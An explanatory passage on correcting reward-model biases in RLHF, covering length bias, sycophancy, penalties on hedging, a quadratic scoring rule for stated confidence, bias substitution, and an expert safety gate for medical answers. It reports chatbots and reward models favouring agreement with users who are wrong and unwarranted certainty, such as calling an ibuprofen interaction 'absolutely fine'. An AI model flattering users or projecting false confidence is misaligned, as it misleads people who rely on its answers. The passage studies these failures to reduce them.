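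Another approach is to train a reward model to score length and quality separately, reduce the correlation between the two scores, and use only the quality score to train the chatbot. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead estimates how reward rises with length and removes that trend. To check the result, it tests whether the reward model is about as accurate on pairs in which people preferred the longer answer (58% of the test set) as on the rest.

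Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before scoring it. The researchers averaged these lists for wordy correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the averages gives a direction, p, that represents wordiness, and they remove some or all of it:

**new h = h − α × (p · h) × p**

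When α is 1, h has no component left in that direction. Across five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question fell from 0.10 to 0.04. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to school maths problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Several of the newer reward models had been trained on data chosen to stop them favouring long answers. They now penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

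Sycophancy was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models scored it above the correct one on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. Removing a direction for agreement also made them less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were right. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports more success with a reward model that learns to separate relevant from irrelevant features during training. Adding a sycophantic opening to answers lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and the new model's by much less.

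These experiments used mathematics, general knowledge and everyday chat, so their results may not carry over to health, legal or financial advice, where a longer answer may contain a necessary warning.

### Penalising unwarranted certainty

Reward models tend to punish hedges even on answers that are wrong. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They propose that rewards should follow this order when the reward model is capable of judging the question:

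**correct ≥ correct with a hedge ≥ wrong with a hedge ≥ wrong**

Removing the direction for hedging brought all five models closer to this order. They also tested whether a reward model preferred a "high confidence" label on questions it could answer and a lower one on the rest. These are the correlations, for which higher is better:

| Reward model | Unmodified | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
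| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the first model but destroyed useful information in the other two, whose preferences already reflected the knowledge they encoded. Engineers therefore have to tune the correction's strength for each reward model.

Where someone knows the right answers, a scoring rule can penalise false certainty directly. The chatbot states a probability that its answer is right and earns:

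**reward = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²**

The chatbot states how confident it is in an answer, and its score is 1 minus the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chatbot is right 60% of the time, claiming 90% confidence scores 0.67 on average, and claiming 60% scores 0.76, the highest average possible. The rule doesn't cover tone, so a chatbot could still write "absolutely fine" above a modest percentage.

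### When one cue replaces another

Suppressing one cue can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and a penalty for each token it wrote. These are the results without the penalty and at its highest setting:

| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
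| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate. Preference training without the penalty had left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was responsible. One likely reason is that a model can shorten its answers by dropping hedges. Scores on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed both changes.

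The covariance rule from preference training makes the mechanism clearer. Subtracting λ times the length from the reward changes the shift in confidence by roughly:

**−λ × Cov(length, confidence) / β**

Suppose a chatbot's shorter answers tend to be more confident, with a covariance of −0.3 when length is in hundreds of words and confidence is on a seven-point scale. If λ and β are both 0.2, the length penalty raises confidence by 0.3 points, even though the reward for confidence is unchanged.

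The covariance depends on the answers that a particular chatbot tends to write, so the same corrected reward model can work well with one chatbot and badly with another. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can always tell the two cases apart. A chatbot penalized for length could likewise shift toward agreeing with users. When eight models responded to Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, the responses that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. In the experiment with Llama, however, the length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy.

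A correction can also reverse the original bias. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a model on mathematics with a reward that favoured short answers, and tested four strengths of correction:

| Strength of correction | Change in answer length |
|---|---|
| None | −35.2% |
| Weaker | −4.2% |
| Stronger | +12.8% |
| Full | +33.6% |

The full correction lengthened answers almost as much as the uncorrected reward had shortened them.

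Developers can catch these problems by examining what a chatbot writes after training with the corrected reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, with at least two different starting models. This list leaves out warmth, so a developer would have to add it. The paper also surveyed 30 published studies of corrections, and none had reported enough to show that a bias was gone rather than replaced.

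### Adding knowledge of correctness

Even if a correction removed every effect of style from the ratings of the ibuprofen answers, raters who had never heard of the interaction would rate the correct and wrong answers the same. A reward model trained on those ratings would not learn to score the safe answer higher.

Adding more raters would not help, and could make matters worse if the wrong answer sounds more plausible. Suppose each rater independently has a 45% chance of choosing the correct answer. The majority of 101 raters would then be right about 16% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 raters less than 0.1% of the time.

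Experts or an answer key have to supply the missing information, and the scoring has to prevent a pleasant style from outweighing it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) does this with a safety gate:

**score = 0 if the answer contains a safety-critical error; otherwise, points earned / points available**

It also adjusts for length, but an answer with such an error still scores zero however short it is. A company could use the same rule in preference training by having experts decide which answers pass and lay raters choose among those. The warm answer that calls ibuprofen "absolutely fine" would then get no reward, while a warm and correct one could still be preferred to a curt one.

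Experts can check only a small share of the answers a chatbot produces during training, so a reward model trained on their verdicts has to score the rest. It may detect the warfarin error but miss a similar one with a less common drug.
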